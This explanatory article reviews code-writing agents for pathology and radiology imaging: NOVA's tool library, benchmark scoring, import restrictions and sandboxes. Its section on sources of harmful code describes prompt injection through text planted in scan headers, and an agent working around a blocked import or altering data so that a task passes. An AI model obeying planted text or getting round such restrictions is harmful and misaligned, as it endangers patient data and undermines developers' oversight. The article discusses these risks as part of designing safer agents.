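# Code-writing agents for medical image analysis: tool libraries, import restrictions and sandboxes

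## How a code-writing agent analyses medical images

A code agent is a language model that acts by writing code. The software around the model, called its harness, runs each piece of code and returns the output as text, and the model then writes more code or gives an answer. Researchers use these agents to count cells on microscope slides, measure tumours on CT scans, and test whether patients whose tissue shows a certain visible feature survive longer. The agents mostly write Python, which has free libraries for image processing, statistics and machine learning. Some also receive a tool library, which is a set of prewritten functions for jobs such as outlining cell nuclei, with a description of each function's inputs and outputs.

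Usually no person reads the agent's code before it runs, and it may run on a computer that holds patients' scans or a research group's only copy of its data. Developers therefore restrict the code, commonly by refusing certain Python modules such as os, which gives a program access to the operating system. But a program that cannot reach the file system freely may fail at some legitimate part of the analysis. How much these rules protect the data, and how much they limit the analysis, depends on how the agents work.

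### Slides, scans and the Dice score

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, which often contains billions of pixels. The file stores the slide at several magnifications, so a program can find the tissue on a small overview and then read only the regions it needs in detail. *NOVA* (Vaidya, Meissen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a code agent for pathology, includes a question that relies on this structure. The agent must work at the lowest resolution to find what percentage of the tissue takes up more of the stain that marks nuclei than of the stain that marks the surrounding protein.

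Computed tomography (CT) produces a volume, a stack of cross-sectional slices that form a three-dimensional grid with one value for each small block of tissue, or voxel. Language models that accept images take flat pictures, so an agent has to choose which slices to look at. One of the agents compared in *LesionAgent* (2026), a study of tumour tracking across successive CT scans, writes Python to render slices as pictures and then inspects them.

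Much of the work on both kinds of image comes down to segmentation, which means marking the pixels or voxels that belong to a structure such as a tumour. The result is a mask. Researchers commonly compare a predicted mask A with a reference mask B by the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose a specialist marked 100 pixels as tumour, the agent's code marked 80, and the two masks share 72. The Dice score is then 2 × 72 / 180 = 0.80. The code missed 28 tumour pixels and wrongly marked 8, but the score would be the same if it had missed 8 and wrongly marked 28. Dice also gives large structures most of the weight. In a scan with one tumour of 1,000 voxels and another of 20, a mask that fits the first perfectly and misses the second scores 2,000 / 2,020, or 0.99, although the small tumour may be the one that matters to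 the patient.

### One request through the loop

Vaidya and colleagues asked their agent to work out what percentage of the nuclei in each breast-tissue image in a folder were cancerous. The agent had to divide the number of neoplastic nuclei (those of the tumour) by the total number of nuclei, multiply by 100, leave out anything classed as background, and save the percentages to two decimal places in a file named answer.json.

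The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions on writing code, descriptions of the tools, and any special instructions from the user. One of the tools is a function that outlines the nuclei in an image and sorts them into six classes. The model reads the prompt and the request, then replies with a short statement of its reasoning and a piece of code. A sensible first piece would run the nuclei function on a single image and print the result. A Python interpreter runs the code, and the harness adds the printed output to the text that the model reads next. This output shows what the classes are called and how the function arranges its results, so the model's second piece of code can process the whole folder of images.

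Suppose the function finds 500 objects in the first image and labels 100 as background and 220 as neoplastic. Excluding the background, the neoplastic percentage is 220 / 400 × 100 = 55.00. Code that included the background would give 220 / 500 × 100 = 44.00, and it would also run without errors. The benchmark accepts answers within 15% of the reference, so 44 would count as wrong if the reference were 55. A last piece of code writes the file. In NOVA, the loop stops when the model determines that it has answered the request, or after 20 rounds.

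Vaidya and colleagues also include code from real runs. In one, the agent had three images of a patient's tumour and had to name the type of breast cancer. Its code passed each image to a scoring function, kept the results in a list and printed them. In the next round, it added up the scores in that list for each type, which came to 1.981 for invasive ductal cancer, 1.012 for metaplastic and 0.007 for invasive lobular, and reported the type with the highest total. It could reuse the list because the interpreter keeps variables between rounds, as Hugging Face's *Python code executors* documents for smolagents, the open-source library on which NOVA runs.

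The answer was wrong. The tumour was metaplastic, and the scoring function had rated the images incorrectly. Nothing in the printed output would have shown this. In general, the model can use error messages to repair code that crashes, but it gets no message when code runs and gives a wrong number. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent framework that research groups can host themselves, notes the same limit in its own execution checks.

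Agents for other kinds of scan work in a similar way but pay more attention to the data at the start. *AutoMedImg*, the system in *Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-based Context Engineering* (2026), begins with scripts that examine the file structure, image dimensions, type of scan and distribution of intensities. This matters because the same organ can have different intensity values in two datasets, and code that assumes the wrong range may still produce a plausible mask.

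### Why code instead of single tool calls

In an older arrangement, the agent doesn't write programs. The model names one tool and its arguments in a fixed format, often JSON (a plain-text format of labelled fields), and the harness runs that tool and returns the result. At one call per round, a folder of 200 images takes 200 rounds, and every list of nuclei passes through the model before the final calculation. A program can process the whole folder in one loop and keep the lists in the interpreter's memory as variables, so the model receives only the percentages that the code prints.

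Code also lets the agent combine tools with ordinary statistics. One of NOVA's test questions is whether the average shape of a tumour's nuclei improves a prediction of survival that already uses the patient's age and cancer stage. To answer it, the agent must measure nuclei in every image, average the measurements for each patient, fit two survival models on five different splits of the data, and compare how well they rank patients. A developer could write a tool for this question, but would need a different tool for the next question.

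Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the general case for agents that act by writing code, an approach they named CodeAct, in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They argued that language models have seen a lot of code in training, and that Python already supplies loops, conditions, stored variables, existing packages and error messages. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several calls to several tools, comparing Python, JSON and plain text as the format for each model's actions. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer rounds on average with Python.

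Some models did worse with code, and most of the weaker open models solved almost nothing in any format. But the advantage of code was larger for more capable models, and models have improved a lot since the study. The tasks were in areas such as travel planning and finance, so the study is only indirect evidence about medical images.

Practice has also moved towards agents that write code. Anthropic's engineering article *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) recommends that agents connected to many outside services write code to call their tools. In its example, code filters a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and returns only five rows to the model. *S1-VL* (2026) applies the idea to images: the model writes Python to crop, enlarge or brighten part of a scientific image, then reasons about the result. By November 2026, *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* was testing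 ordinary commercial coding agents on segmentation with one general prompt and no imaging instructions.

Code that a model has just written needs a secure place to run, limits on resources, and monitoring, as Anthropic acknowledges. *LesionAgent* deliberately restricts its main agent to calling fixed tools with set arguments, so that a clinician can follow every logged action and no generated code touches patient data.

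### Modules, imports and the os module

Python programs get most of their functionality from modules, which the Python documentation defines as files of Python definitions and statements. A program imports a module to use it. For example, "import statistics" makes functions for the mean and the variance available. Importing a module also runs its top-level code, meaning the statements outside any function, so *MuninAI* puts its protections in place before the first import.

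The os module lets a program interact with the operating system, the software that controls files, running programs and hardware. Python documentation's *Brief tour of the standard library* shows how to use it to find the current folder, move to another, and pass a command to the system shell, which can start any program the user is allowed to start. Python documentation's *os* also describes functions for reading and changing environment variables and for working with processes and user identities. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits when it starts, and they often include passwords for online services.

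An image analysis rarely needs most of this. But it may well need to list the files in a folder, and programmers commonly import os to do that. Other standard library modules also interact with things outside the program, including shutil, which copies and moves files, and urllib, which fetches data from the internet.

### Three places for a restriction

A laboratory that wants to ensure an agent never overwrites the original scans can put that restriction in the prompt, the interpreter or the operating system.

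NOVA's prompt forbids the model to use `os`, under the heading of security restrictions. A restriction like this is easy to add and can save the agent from wasting rounds on code that will fail, but it works only as far as the model follows it.

NOVA backs the sentence with a restricted interpreter, a program that runs Python but refuses certain operations. If the model's code imports a module that isn't among the authorised imports (the modules the developers permit), the interpreter stops and returns an error, whether or not the model meant to comply. But an import rule only controls which modules the code can load, so a permitted image library can still write files, including over the originals. A sandbox is an environment meant to confine the effects of the code inside it, and Hugging Face describes the interpreter that comes with smolagents as "not a security sandbox".

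The operating system can limit the whole process, whatever code it runs. *The AI Neuroscientist* (2026), a study of agents for brain-imaging data, runs arbitrary code in containers, which are isolated groups of processes on a shared operating-system kernel. The code can write to one output folder but can only read the task's input files, so it cannot overwrite a scan there, whichever module or library it uses. *MuninAI* sets stricter limits, with no network access, a read-only file system apart from one scratch folder, and caps on memory, processes and running time.

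### Three sources of harmful code

Harmful code probably comes most often from mistakes. The model tries to do what the user asked but writes code that does damage, for instance by overwriting the original images with rescaled ones. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* rates the risk as low but reports that models have attempted potentially dangerous commands while trying to help. A restriction in any of the three places can help against such mistakes, because nobody is trying to get around it.

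Harmful code can also start from an instruction planted in data, known as prompt injection. Hugging Face's example is a web page with hostile text that an agent reads while browsing. Medical files have places for text too, such as the descriptive fields in a scan's header, and once the agent's code prints such a field the words enter the same context as the user's request. The model may then write code for whoever planted them. A rule in the prompt is weak protection in this case, since it is one piece of text competing with another. (Hugging Face also lists a model that someone has deliberately corrupted, and considers this very unlikely with well-known models from trusted providers.)

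The last source is a model that works around a rule to finish its task. No outsider is involved, and the code may be competent. *CODA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, guards against one form of this by making its data folders read-only, so that an agent cannot alter the data to satisfy a task's requirements. In an imaging agent, the behaviour could begin with a refused import. The interpreter returns an error, but the task still requires a list of the files, so the model looks for another way to get one. The loop encourages this, because a code agent gets most of its work done by trying again after errors. The second attempt may be a sensible use of a permitted module or a breach of the rule's purpose, depending on what the developers meant to prevent when they blocked the first.

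## What a library of imaging tools adds to a code-writing agent

Vaidya and colleagues released NOVA in November 2025 and tested it with and without its imaging tools on the same questions, which gives a rough measure of what the tools add. The rest of the system is fairly ordinary. The default model, GPT-4.1, is a general OpenAI model with no extra training in pathology. It writes code for a Python 3.11 interpreter that works directly on the user's files. The developers added a library of 49 tools and a short set of instructions on how to approach a task.

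### The 49 tools

Each tool is a Python function that does one small job. About half of them work on a single whole-slide image. They read its metadata, outline the tissue, cut the tissue into tiles, or turn each tile into a list of numbers that a classifier can use. One group of tools runs the same steps on folders of slides, and another checks which steps have already produced usable files for a folder. The other four groups describe or score small image regions, outline and measure nuclei, train slide classifiers, and search the documentation of Trident, LazySlide and HoVer-Net, the open-source packages the developers used to build the library.

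The tools differ widely in how much work they save. The tool that computes the area inside an outline replaces a line or two of code. To outline nuclei, the library runs HoVer-Net, a neural network trained on images in which experts had marked the nuclei, and an agent can't write code that replaces that training in its 20 rounds.

Vaidya and colleagues kept the tools small so that the model could combine them for many questions. Hugging Face's *Building good agents* instead recommends merging tools wherever possible, because each call the model has to decide on is another chance for a mistake. In its example, an agent for a surf-trip company gets the travel distance and the weather from one function instead of two. This argument is weaker for an agent that writes code, since it can call several small tools in one round. But the agent still has to call them in the right order and pass the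 output of each to the next in the right form.

### How descriptions guide the model

For each tool, the model receives a name, a description, the type and meaning of each input, and the type of the output, as Hugging Face's *Tools* explains. It doesn't receive the tool's code, so it has to work out from this text which tool fits the task, what to pass to it and what it will return.

NOVA's tool descriptions can be long. The one for outlining tissue in a folder of slides identifies this as the first step in processing a slide, specifies what the folders must contain, and names every field in the result. It also covers 12 arguments, ten of them with default values. Some of these defaults affect the scientific results. For example, the tool counts holes in the tissue as tissue by default, and a different setting would give a different tissue area without any error message.

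Hugging Face uses a weather tool to show the difference between a poor description and a good one. The poor version takes a date and time but doesn't specify their format, and it returns three unlabelled numbers. The better version specifies the format, repeats it in the error message, and labels the temperature, the risk of rain and the wave height.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, measured how much such wording matters. They rewrote the descriptions of thousands of web services without changing the services. GPT-4.1, NOVA's default model, then completed 44.6% of multi-step requests, compared with 33.5% under the original descriptions. The test always ran the correct service at each step, whatever the model had chosen, so that one mistake didn't affect later steps. The original descriptions were mostly poor and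 rarely stated the limits on inputs, so NOVA's more careful ones probably leave less room for improvement.

Tool descriptions are often poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through MCP, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. It counted 3,449 cases in which a parameter's meaning was described incorrectly and 3,093 with no description of what the tool returns.

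Adding tool descriptions can also hurt performance, because the model has to process them all. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when the prompt described all 158 tools instead of only those relevant to the open application. NOVA's users can choose which groups of tools to load, but in the main benchmark runs the prompt described all 49 tools. Vaidya and colleagues don't report results with a smaller selection.

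### The SlideQuest questions and their scoring

The benchmark, SlideQuest, has 90 questions, all about breast cancer. A pathologist and a biomedical scientist checked each one. The 25 DataQA questions are about whole-slide files, such as their magnification or the size of their tissue regions. The 25 CellularQA questions involve finding, classifying and measuring nuclei. The 25 PatchQA questions use small image regions, often with a table of patient data, and many need statistics or a trained classifier. The 15 SlideQA questions cover diagnosis from whole slides, experiments with slide classifiers, and searches for similar slides.

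The reference answers come from experts' annotations, from patients' recorded diagnoses, and from Python code that people wrote and checked. A scoring program compares them with the agent's answer file. It first matches the entries in the two files, so that the agent doesn't lose marks for using a different but valid format. A number passes if it is within a set tolerance of the reference, usually 15%, and a text answer passes if it is on a list of acceptable ones. An agent that saves no answer file gets zero for the question.

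For example, one question asks for the percentage of cancerous nuclei in each image of a folder. Suppose the folder holds four images with reference values of 55%, 80%, 20% and 4%, and the agent answers 50%, 75%, 24% and 6%. The first two answers are off by 9% and 6% of the reference, so they pass. The other two are off by 20% and 50%, so they fail, although the last has the smallest error in percentage points. With two of four values correct, the agent would score 0.5. The published results imply partial credit of this kind, because NOVA averaged 0.477 but scored zero on only a third of the questions.

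For other questions, the tolerance is too loose. In the question on survival and the shape of nuclei, the formatting example uses scores of 0.652 for the model without the shape measurement and 0.687 for the model with it. If those were the true values, an agent that swapped them would be off by about 5% on each and would get full marks for the opposite conclusion.

### How much the tools added

Vaidya and colleagues compared NOVA with three simpler set-ups. In the first, the model could not run code. In the second it could run code once, and in the third it could read the output and try again for up to 20 rounds. They then tested NOVA without its custom tools, and with only a search function for the documentation of the three underlying packages. The table gives average scores over three runs, all with GPT-4.1.

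| Set-up | DataQA | CellularQA | PatchQA | SlideQA | All 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One code execution | 0.377 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| Code execution with retries | 0.443 | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.259 | 0.269 |
| NOVA without custom tools | 0.537 | 0.152 | 0.222 | 0.439 | 0.326 |
| NOVA with documentation search only | 0.556 | 0.165 | 0.213 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
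| NOVA with all 49 tools | 0.777 | 0.323 | 0.335 | 0.472 | 0.477 |

The model alone was almost certain to score zero because it could not open an image or save an answer file. A more informative result is that allowing several executions instead of one raised the overall score from 0.154 to 0.269. The largest improvement was in PatchQA, where an answer often depends on a chain of measurements and statistics.

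NOVA scored 0.208 higher than the set-up with retries, but the tools account for only part of that difference. The set-up with retries also lacked NOVA's added instructions to break a task into steps and to use existing image-processing libraries before writing new code. NOVA without custom tools scored 0.326, so about 0.057 of the difference seems to come from the instructions and 0.151 from the tools.

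DataQA gained the most from the tools, at 0.240, followed by CellularQA at 0.171 and PatchQA at 0.113. These three categories account for about 96% of the overall improvement. The tools also shortened a DataQA run from 4.20 hours to 2.76.

On SlideQA the tools added only 0.033, about one standard error of the difference, so the gain could easily be chance. The failure rate (the share of questions with a score of zero) was no lower with the tools. Over the three runs, it works out to 19 failures in 45 attempts with them and 17 in 45 without them. NOVA beat the set-up with retries on SlideQA by 0.213, but 0.180 of this lead remained without the tools.

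The tools made surprisingly little difference here, given that the library has two dozen functions for single slides and most SlideQA questions call for a pretrained model that can interpret a whole slide. Loose scoring may be part of the reason. In one question, the agent must sort slides into two groups by how likely the tumour is to have a TP53 mutation, then report each group's size and average survival, and a p-value for the difference. The tolerance for the survival averages is 1.0. If that means 100%, as the scoring rules suggest, any figure up to twice the reference passes, and an agent that sorted the slides at random would probably pass on both averages.

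### Shared definitions

The large gain on DataQA is also surprising at first. Vaidya and colleagues expected strong performance in this category because language models already know how to read slide metadata, but the model scored only 0.537 without the tools. Ten of the 25 questions require the agent to separate tissue from background, which two programmers could do in different but equally defensible ways. A tool that follows the same definitions as the reference answer therefore gains an advantage that has little to do with better image analysis.

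One of the published failures seems to be a case of this. The agent had to compute the convexity of the tissue on a slide, which compares the tissue's area with that of its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses it. The agent divided the tissue area by the hull area and got 0.856, while the reference was 1.196. Vaidya and colleagues attribute the error to the agent including holes in the tissue area, although the tissue tool had already supplied the right value. But a region can't be larger than its convex hull, so the reference must divide the hull area by the tissue area. Inverting the agent's figure gives 1.168, which is within 3% of the reference even with the holes included, so the agent failed mostly because it chose the other ratio.

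### Why the documentation helped so little

Access to the documentation raised the score by only 0.011, and the failure rate rose from 44.1% to 49.6%. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that documentation isn't enough for an agent to build effective tools and that careful manual design remains essential.

This may be too strong. The paper's list of libraries available to the agent's code doesn't include Trident, LazySlide or HoVer-Net. If the same list applied in this test, the agent was reading instructions for software it couldn't import, so the result is little evidence of what it could have built with the packages themselves.

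The same restriction affects the comparison between tools and no tools. An agent without the nuclei tool also lacks the HoVer-Net package, so it has to find nuclei by colour and shape or by some other method. Part of the gain of 0.151 therefore comes from having trained networks. A fairer test of the hand-built tools would give the agent without tools the same networks as ordinary Python packages.

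### Tools compared with a better model

Vaidya and colleagues also changed the model while keeping all the tools. Each price in the table is the total for a million input tokens and a million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Price | DataQA | CellularQA | PatchQA | SlideQA | All 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $2.00 | 0.686 | 0.107 | 0.319 | 0.422 | 0.379 |
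| GPT-4.1 | $10.00 | 0.777 | 0.323 | 0.335 | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.25 | 0.767 | 0.266 | 0.354 | 0.582 | 0.482 |
| GPT-5 | $11.15 | 0.708 | 0.346 | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.498 |

Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 raised the overall score by 0.021, about a seventh of what the tools added. GPT-4.1-mini with the tools scored 0.379, compared with 0.326 for GPT-4.1 without them, at a fifth of the price per token. These results favoured putting effort into the tools for a laboratory making that choice in 2025.

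But the newer models did better on SlideQA, where the tools had hardly helped, and GPT-5 also improved on PatchQA. On DataQA, GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1, although scores varied enough between runs that the drop may not be real. GPT-5 was also slower, averaging 47.4 hours on the 15 SlideQA questions compared with 31.2 for GPT-4.1.

All the tests without tools used GPT-4.1. A stronger model might need the tools less, because it can write more of the functions itself, or it might use them better. The published scores don't include GPT-5 without tools, so they can't show which is the case.

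### What the scores cannot separate

Each tool consists of a working function and a description, and NOVA's tests add or remove the two together. The tissue tool's description would also help an agent write its own code, since it covers details such as which step comes first and whether holes count as tissue. Guo and colleagues found that wording alone made a difference of 11 percentage points on multi-step requests, so the descriptions may account for a good part of NOVA's gain. The tests also didn't include the tools without NOVA's added instructions. Under these instructions, the model should write its own functions only when the existing tools and libraries can't do the job, so the instructions may have a larger effect when there are tools to use.

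The scores also mix the tools' mistakes with the agent's. In CellularQA, NOVA sometimes chose the correct nuclei tool and still lost marks because HoVer-Net had misidentified the nuclei. Its average of 0.323 in that category is therefore partly a measure of HoVer-Net. One way to separate the two would be to replace the network's output with the experts' own annotations and run the agent again. If the score rose to nearly 1, the agent's code was sound and the laboratory needs a better network. As Vaidya and colleagues acknowledge, their evaluation doesn't make this distinction. (They do sort a set of complete failures by cause, including some that came from limits on the code.)

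SlideQuest also checks only the final file. An agent that guesses or invents data gets the marks if its answer falls within the tolerance.

The intermediate work in NOVA's case study, a longer exercise on four molecular subtypes of breast cancer, is just as hard to judge. The agent had web search, up to 200 rounds, and memory that lasted between requests. It read about the subtypes, analysed example slides of each, and wrote a report on how they differ. Vaidya and colleagues found that the results closely matched known findings, and describe the study as verified by a pathologist. But the agent had looked up those findings before it examined the slides. Its measurements were also limited. For the Luminal A subtype, the report counts 38 nuclei, only three of them neoplastic. It attributes a high rate of cell division to two of the subtypes, although none of the 49 tools counts dividing cells.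 The case study shows that the agent can link many tools over a long task, but it is weak evidence that the agent can discover anything.

### Evidence since 2025

NOVA's scores date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. No one appears to have published SlideQuest results for a 2026 model. The nearest later work in pathology, *TIAgent* (Rao, Eastwood and colleagues, 2026), uses a different benchmark, also with 90 tasks. It tests 14 models on requests that each need one operation from a fixed catalogue, such as outlining nuclei or extracting features. Unlike SlideQuest, it scores the choice of operation separately from the operation's settings.

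Some of the weaker models usually chose the right operation but often set its parameters incorrectly. Gemma3-12B, a small open model, chose the right operation in 92.2% of tasks but set its parameters correctly in only 57.8%. A system built on such a model would often run the right tool with the wrong parameters, and might well still return a plausible number. The best model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, got both right in 96.7% of tasks.

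The best recent models can usually pick a well-described tool and configure it for a single step. A SlideQuest question may need a dozen such steps, and even an agent that got each step right 96.7% of the time would complete all twelve without a mistake only about two times in three, assuming errors were independent and never corrected. Rao and colleagues have not yet reported scores for longer workflows. All their tasks use the catalogue, so they don't show how well the same models would do with ordinary Python packages and no imaging tools.

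## How newer coding agents do without imaging tools

NOVA's tools added 0.151 to its score in 2025. A year later, *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* tested newer coding agents that wrote segmentation programs without a tool library. On 2D images, their best programs nearly matched the standard specialist software. But these agents had labelled images to learn from and a score for each attempt, neither of which NOVA had when it outlined nuclei.

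### Thirteen tasks and four settings

The study tested four commercial agents as sold: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The 13 tasks use X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images, and include outlining narrowed heart arteries, heart chambers and brain tumours. Nine use 2D images and four use 3D volumes. Eight of the 13 tasks come from datasets that became public only after the agents' training had ended, so the agents can't have memorised the solutions.

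In each run, the agent received a short task description and separate sets of labelled images for training and validation. It could try any method the setting allowed, measure the Dice score on the validation images, and revise its code. Nobody helped the agent. It then delivered a program, which the researchers froze and ran on separate test images. The agent's code ran on a CPU in a sandbox with no network access, so it couldn't download a trained model.

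The 91 runs covered four settings. In 40 runs, the agents could use only classical methods, without neural networks. In 39 runs, they could also train networks from scratch with PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, and MONAI, a library of components for medical imaging. These agents had imaging software, but no network already trained to find tumours. The last 12 runs added MedSAM and MedSAM2, two networks that other researchers had trained on large collections of masks. The agents had to use these networks unchanged in six of the runs and could train them further in the other six.

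The study compared the agents' programs with nnU-Net, a widely used tool that sets up a segmentation network for a new dataset. nnU-Net measures properties such as image size and voxel spacing, then uses built-in rules to choose the preprocessing, the network's dimensions and the training settings. The user supplies labelled images and usually a graphics processor (GPU), which trains networks much faster than a CPU. The researchers trained nnU-Net from scratch on a GPU for every task.

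### Close to nnU-Net on flat images

The table gives the average Dice score on the test images.

| Tasks | nnU-Net | Agents' networks, best run | Agents' networks, median run | Agents' classical methods, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 2D tasks | 0.605 | 0.602 | 0.574 | 0.494 |
| Four 3D tasks | 0.779 | 0.664 | 0.637 | 0.685 |

The figure of 0.602 uses the best of about three runs on each task. This slightly overstates performance in practice, because a laboratory would have to choose a program before seeing its test score. The median run, a fairer measure, reached 95% of nnU-Net's score, and even the weakest runs reached 92%.

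An average of about 0.6 is not high, and both the agents' programs and nnU-Net scored below 0.5 on roughly a quarter of the 2D masks. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. On one set of heart ultrasound images, the agents' best program scored 0.916 and nnU-Net 0.921. On one set of images of narrowed arteries, the agents scored 0.152 and nnU-Net 0.090, both too low to be of much use to a cardiologist.

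On the 3D tasks, the best networks reached 85% of nnU-Net's score and the best classical programs reached 88%. This is surprising because the classical programs had four hours instead of eight, and networks had improved the score in all 22 matched comparisons on 2D tasks. The networks probably lacked computing power. nnU-Net needed a median of 27 GPU-hours to train on each 3D task, far more computation than a CPU can do in eight hours. The agents had no GPU, so the study can't show how much of the gap would remain with one.

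In a small test with one agent, Claude Opus 5.5, adding the MedSAM models, with further training allowed, changed the Dice score by only 0.005 across six 2D tasks. MedSAM outlines whatever lies inside a box drawn on the image, so to segment a narrowed artery, the agent's program must first find the narrowing and draw a box around it. The result is therefore weak evidence about tools that both find and outline their targets, such as HoVer-Net, the network behind NOVA's nuclei tool.

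### Agents misjudged their own revisions

The study then tested whether the agents could improve individual masks. For 50 test images per task, an agent looked at the outline its frozen program had drawn over the image, but never saw the reference mask. In each of up to five rounds, it could change the program's settings or edit the mask with code, and it rated the result from 0 to 100.

Across all runs, this review raised the average Dice score by 0.027 and the average for the worst tenth of masks from 0.173 to 0.264. Most of the gain came in the first round, when the agents removed large areas that were obviously not part of the structure.

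After that, the agents mostly couldn't tell whether they were making progress. They changed the mask in 2,107 cases and rated the new version higher in 91% of them, but the true Dice score rose in only 50%. In one case, the agent raised its rating from 45 to 65 while the Dice score fell from 0.85 to 0.46. Across different cases, the ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the true scores, so the agents had some idea of which images were difficult, but they were much less reliable at comparing two masks of the same image.

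The researchers repeated the review with 14 of the frozen programs, on 20 images each, but told the agent the true Dice score after every round. The agent still didn't see the reference mask. The programs' original masks averaged 0.659. Review by eye raised the average to 0.689, while review with the true score raised it to 0.790. Of the masks that started below 0.5, the agent raised 30% above 0.5 by eye and 85% with the score.

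### Why a score was worth more than another model

nnU-Net averaged 0.765 on the same images, so replacing the agents' programs with it would have raised the average by 0.106. Keeping the programs and supplying the true score raised it by 0.131.

The Dice score can help so much because the agent can use it to check each change to its mask. In the earlier example, the tumour has 100 pixels and the mask has 80, of which 72 are correct, for a score of 0.80. Suppose the mask includes a separate patch of 8 pixels, and the agent can't tell by eye whether the patch is tumour. It deletes the patch and asks for the new score. If the patch was healthy tissue, the score rises to 144 / 172, or 0.84. If it was tumour, the score falls to 128 / 172, or 0.74, and the agent can put the patch back. It can test a wider border or a different threshold in the same way, and build each new attempt on the best one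 so far.

The results fit this explanation. Of the 0.101 gained over review by eye, 0.089 came from producing better masks and only 0.012 from choosing better among the attempts. When the researchers made agents complete all five rounds on four tasks, rounds two to five added only 0.004 without the score and 0.119 with it. A better model gives the agent a better first mask but no way to check its changes to that mask.

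However, the comparison with nnU-Net isn't fair. The true score is calculated from the reference mask, so the agent gets some information about the answer in every round, while nnU-Net gets one attempt and no feedback. The study uses the true score only to find an upper limit, since hospitals don't have reference masks for new patients. The study also didn't have the agents revise nnU-Net's masks using the score, which might have worked better still.

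A practical substitute would have to estimate the score without a reference. In seven runs, the agents spent an hour training their own estimators on labelled images. These ranked masks of different patients well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.88, but the correlation fell to 0.25 for competing masks of the same patient. On the same cases, the agents averaged 0.709 with the estimators, 0.700 by eye and 0.798 with the true score.

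### A score is not always enough

Agents can fail badly even when they have labels and a score. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested three agents designed for machine-learning competitions on 20 medical imaging challenges. Each agent had labelled training data, a script for scoring its attempts, and 24 hours on a powerful GPU. With GPT-5 as the model, the agents' average percentiles ranged from 4.5 to 12.2.

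Those percentiles slightly understate the agents' performance because they compare the agents with at most the ten best human entries, so a percentile of zero can mean eleventh place. But the raw scores were also very low. On stroke lesions, no agent exceeded a Dice score of 0.04, while the winning human entry scored 0.79. On the pathology challenge PUMA, every valid tissue segmentation scored 0.00.

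On a separate set of older competitions, Kenia and colleagues tried to guide the agents with the winning teams' reports on their methods. The results got worse in 16 combinations of agent and competition and better in only nine. The agents also often overlooked nnU-Net, although it was freely available and suited many of the tasks.

The choice of model did matter on some tasks. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-5, one agent's Dice score on stroke lesions rose from 0.00 to 0.65. Kenia and colleagues consider such differences secondary, because the agent still reached only the 25th percentile. But the increase means that the program went from finding nothing to finding most of the larger lesions, or close to it. The success of much newer models in November 2026 also suggests that the model had been a large part of the problem.

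A later attempt at PUMA shows that this wasn't the whole problem. In *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, Moris and Orlando (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than GPT-5, and reached a Dice score of 0.691 on the tissue task. That placed sixth of 15 teams, and the winner scored 0.783. The researchers ran the model in Claude Code with "skills", which are written instructions for steps such as reviewing the literature or planning an experiment. The agent also had a reusable framework that handled training, logging and evaluation, so it wrote only the parts specific to each task.

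A researcher checked the output of every stage and launched the experiments. The work on PUMA tissue took two days, and the researchers allowed up to 100 training runs per challenge. Moris and Orlando didn't test the skills, the framework, the human checks and the extra time separately, so any of them could account for the success.

*Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-based Context Engineering* removed the parts of its system, AutoMedImg, one at a time. The complete system needed no human interventions on six datasets, whereas commercial coding tools needed 5 to 17. Without the tests that run each piece of code, AutoMedImg needed 3.5 more interventions on average, and its performance fell by 4.5%. Without its written knowledge about medical imaging, it needed only 0.33 more interventions, but its performance fell by 13.7%.

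The tests mainly kept the code running, while the written knowledge mainly made the results accurate. Without AutoMedImg, for example, one model resized CT scans to a fixed number of voxels and ignored the physical size of each voxel. Its code ran but scored 0.0067 on outlining abdominal organs.

These results support giving agents specialist knowledge, but they are the best of three attempts, and the tests of individual parts used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents in the November study used newer models and did well with no written knowledge of imaging and no human help. Newer models may therefore need to be given less specialist knowledge, though the two studies share no datasets.

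### Small validation sets can mislead

An agent can also combine trained tools with a validation score. Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, left three trained networks unchanged and had a language model write the code that prepares images for them and cleans up their output. The networks were Polaris, which detects fluorescent spots, Cellpose, which outlines cells, and MedSAM, which they applied to photographs of skin lesions. The model wrote 60 versions of the code in each of 20 runs and received a score for each version on 25 to 100 labelled images.

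With GPT-4.1, the agent's code scored higher than the code the networks' own developers had written, with 0.867 against 0.841 for Polaris, 0.409 against 0.402 for Cellpose, and 0.971 against 0.820 for MedSAM. (The MedSAM measure adds an overlap score to a boundary score, so its maximum is 2.) The small lead on Cellpose may not be real, because Wang, Horstmann and colleagues picked the agent's 15 best versions by validation score and reported the highest test score among them, while they tested only one version of the developers' code.

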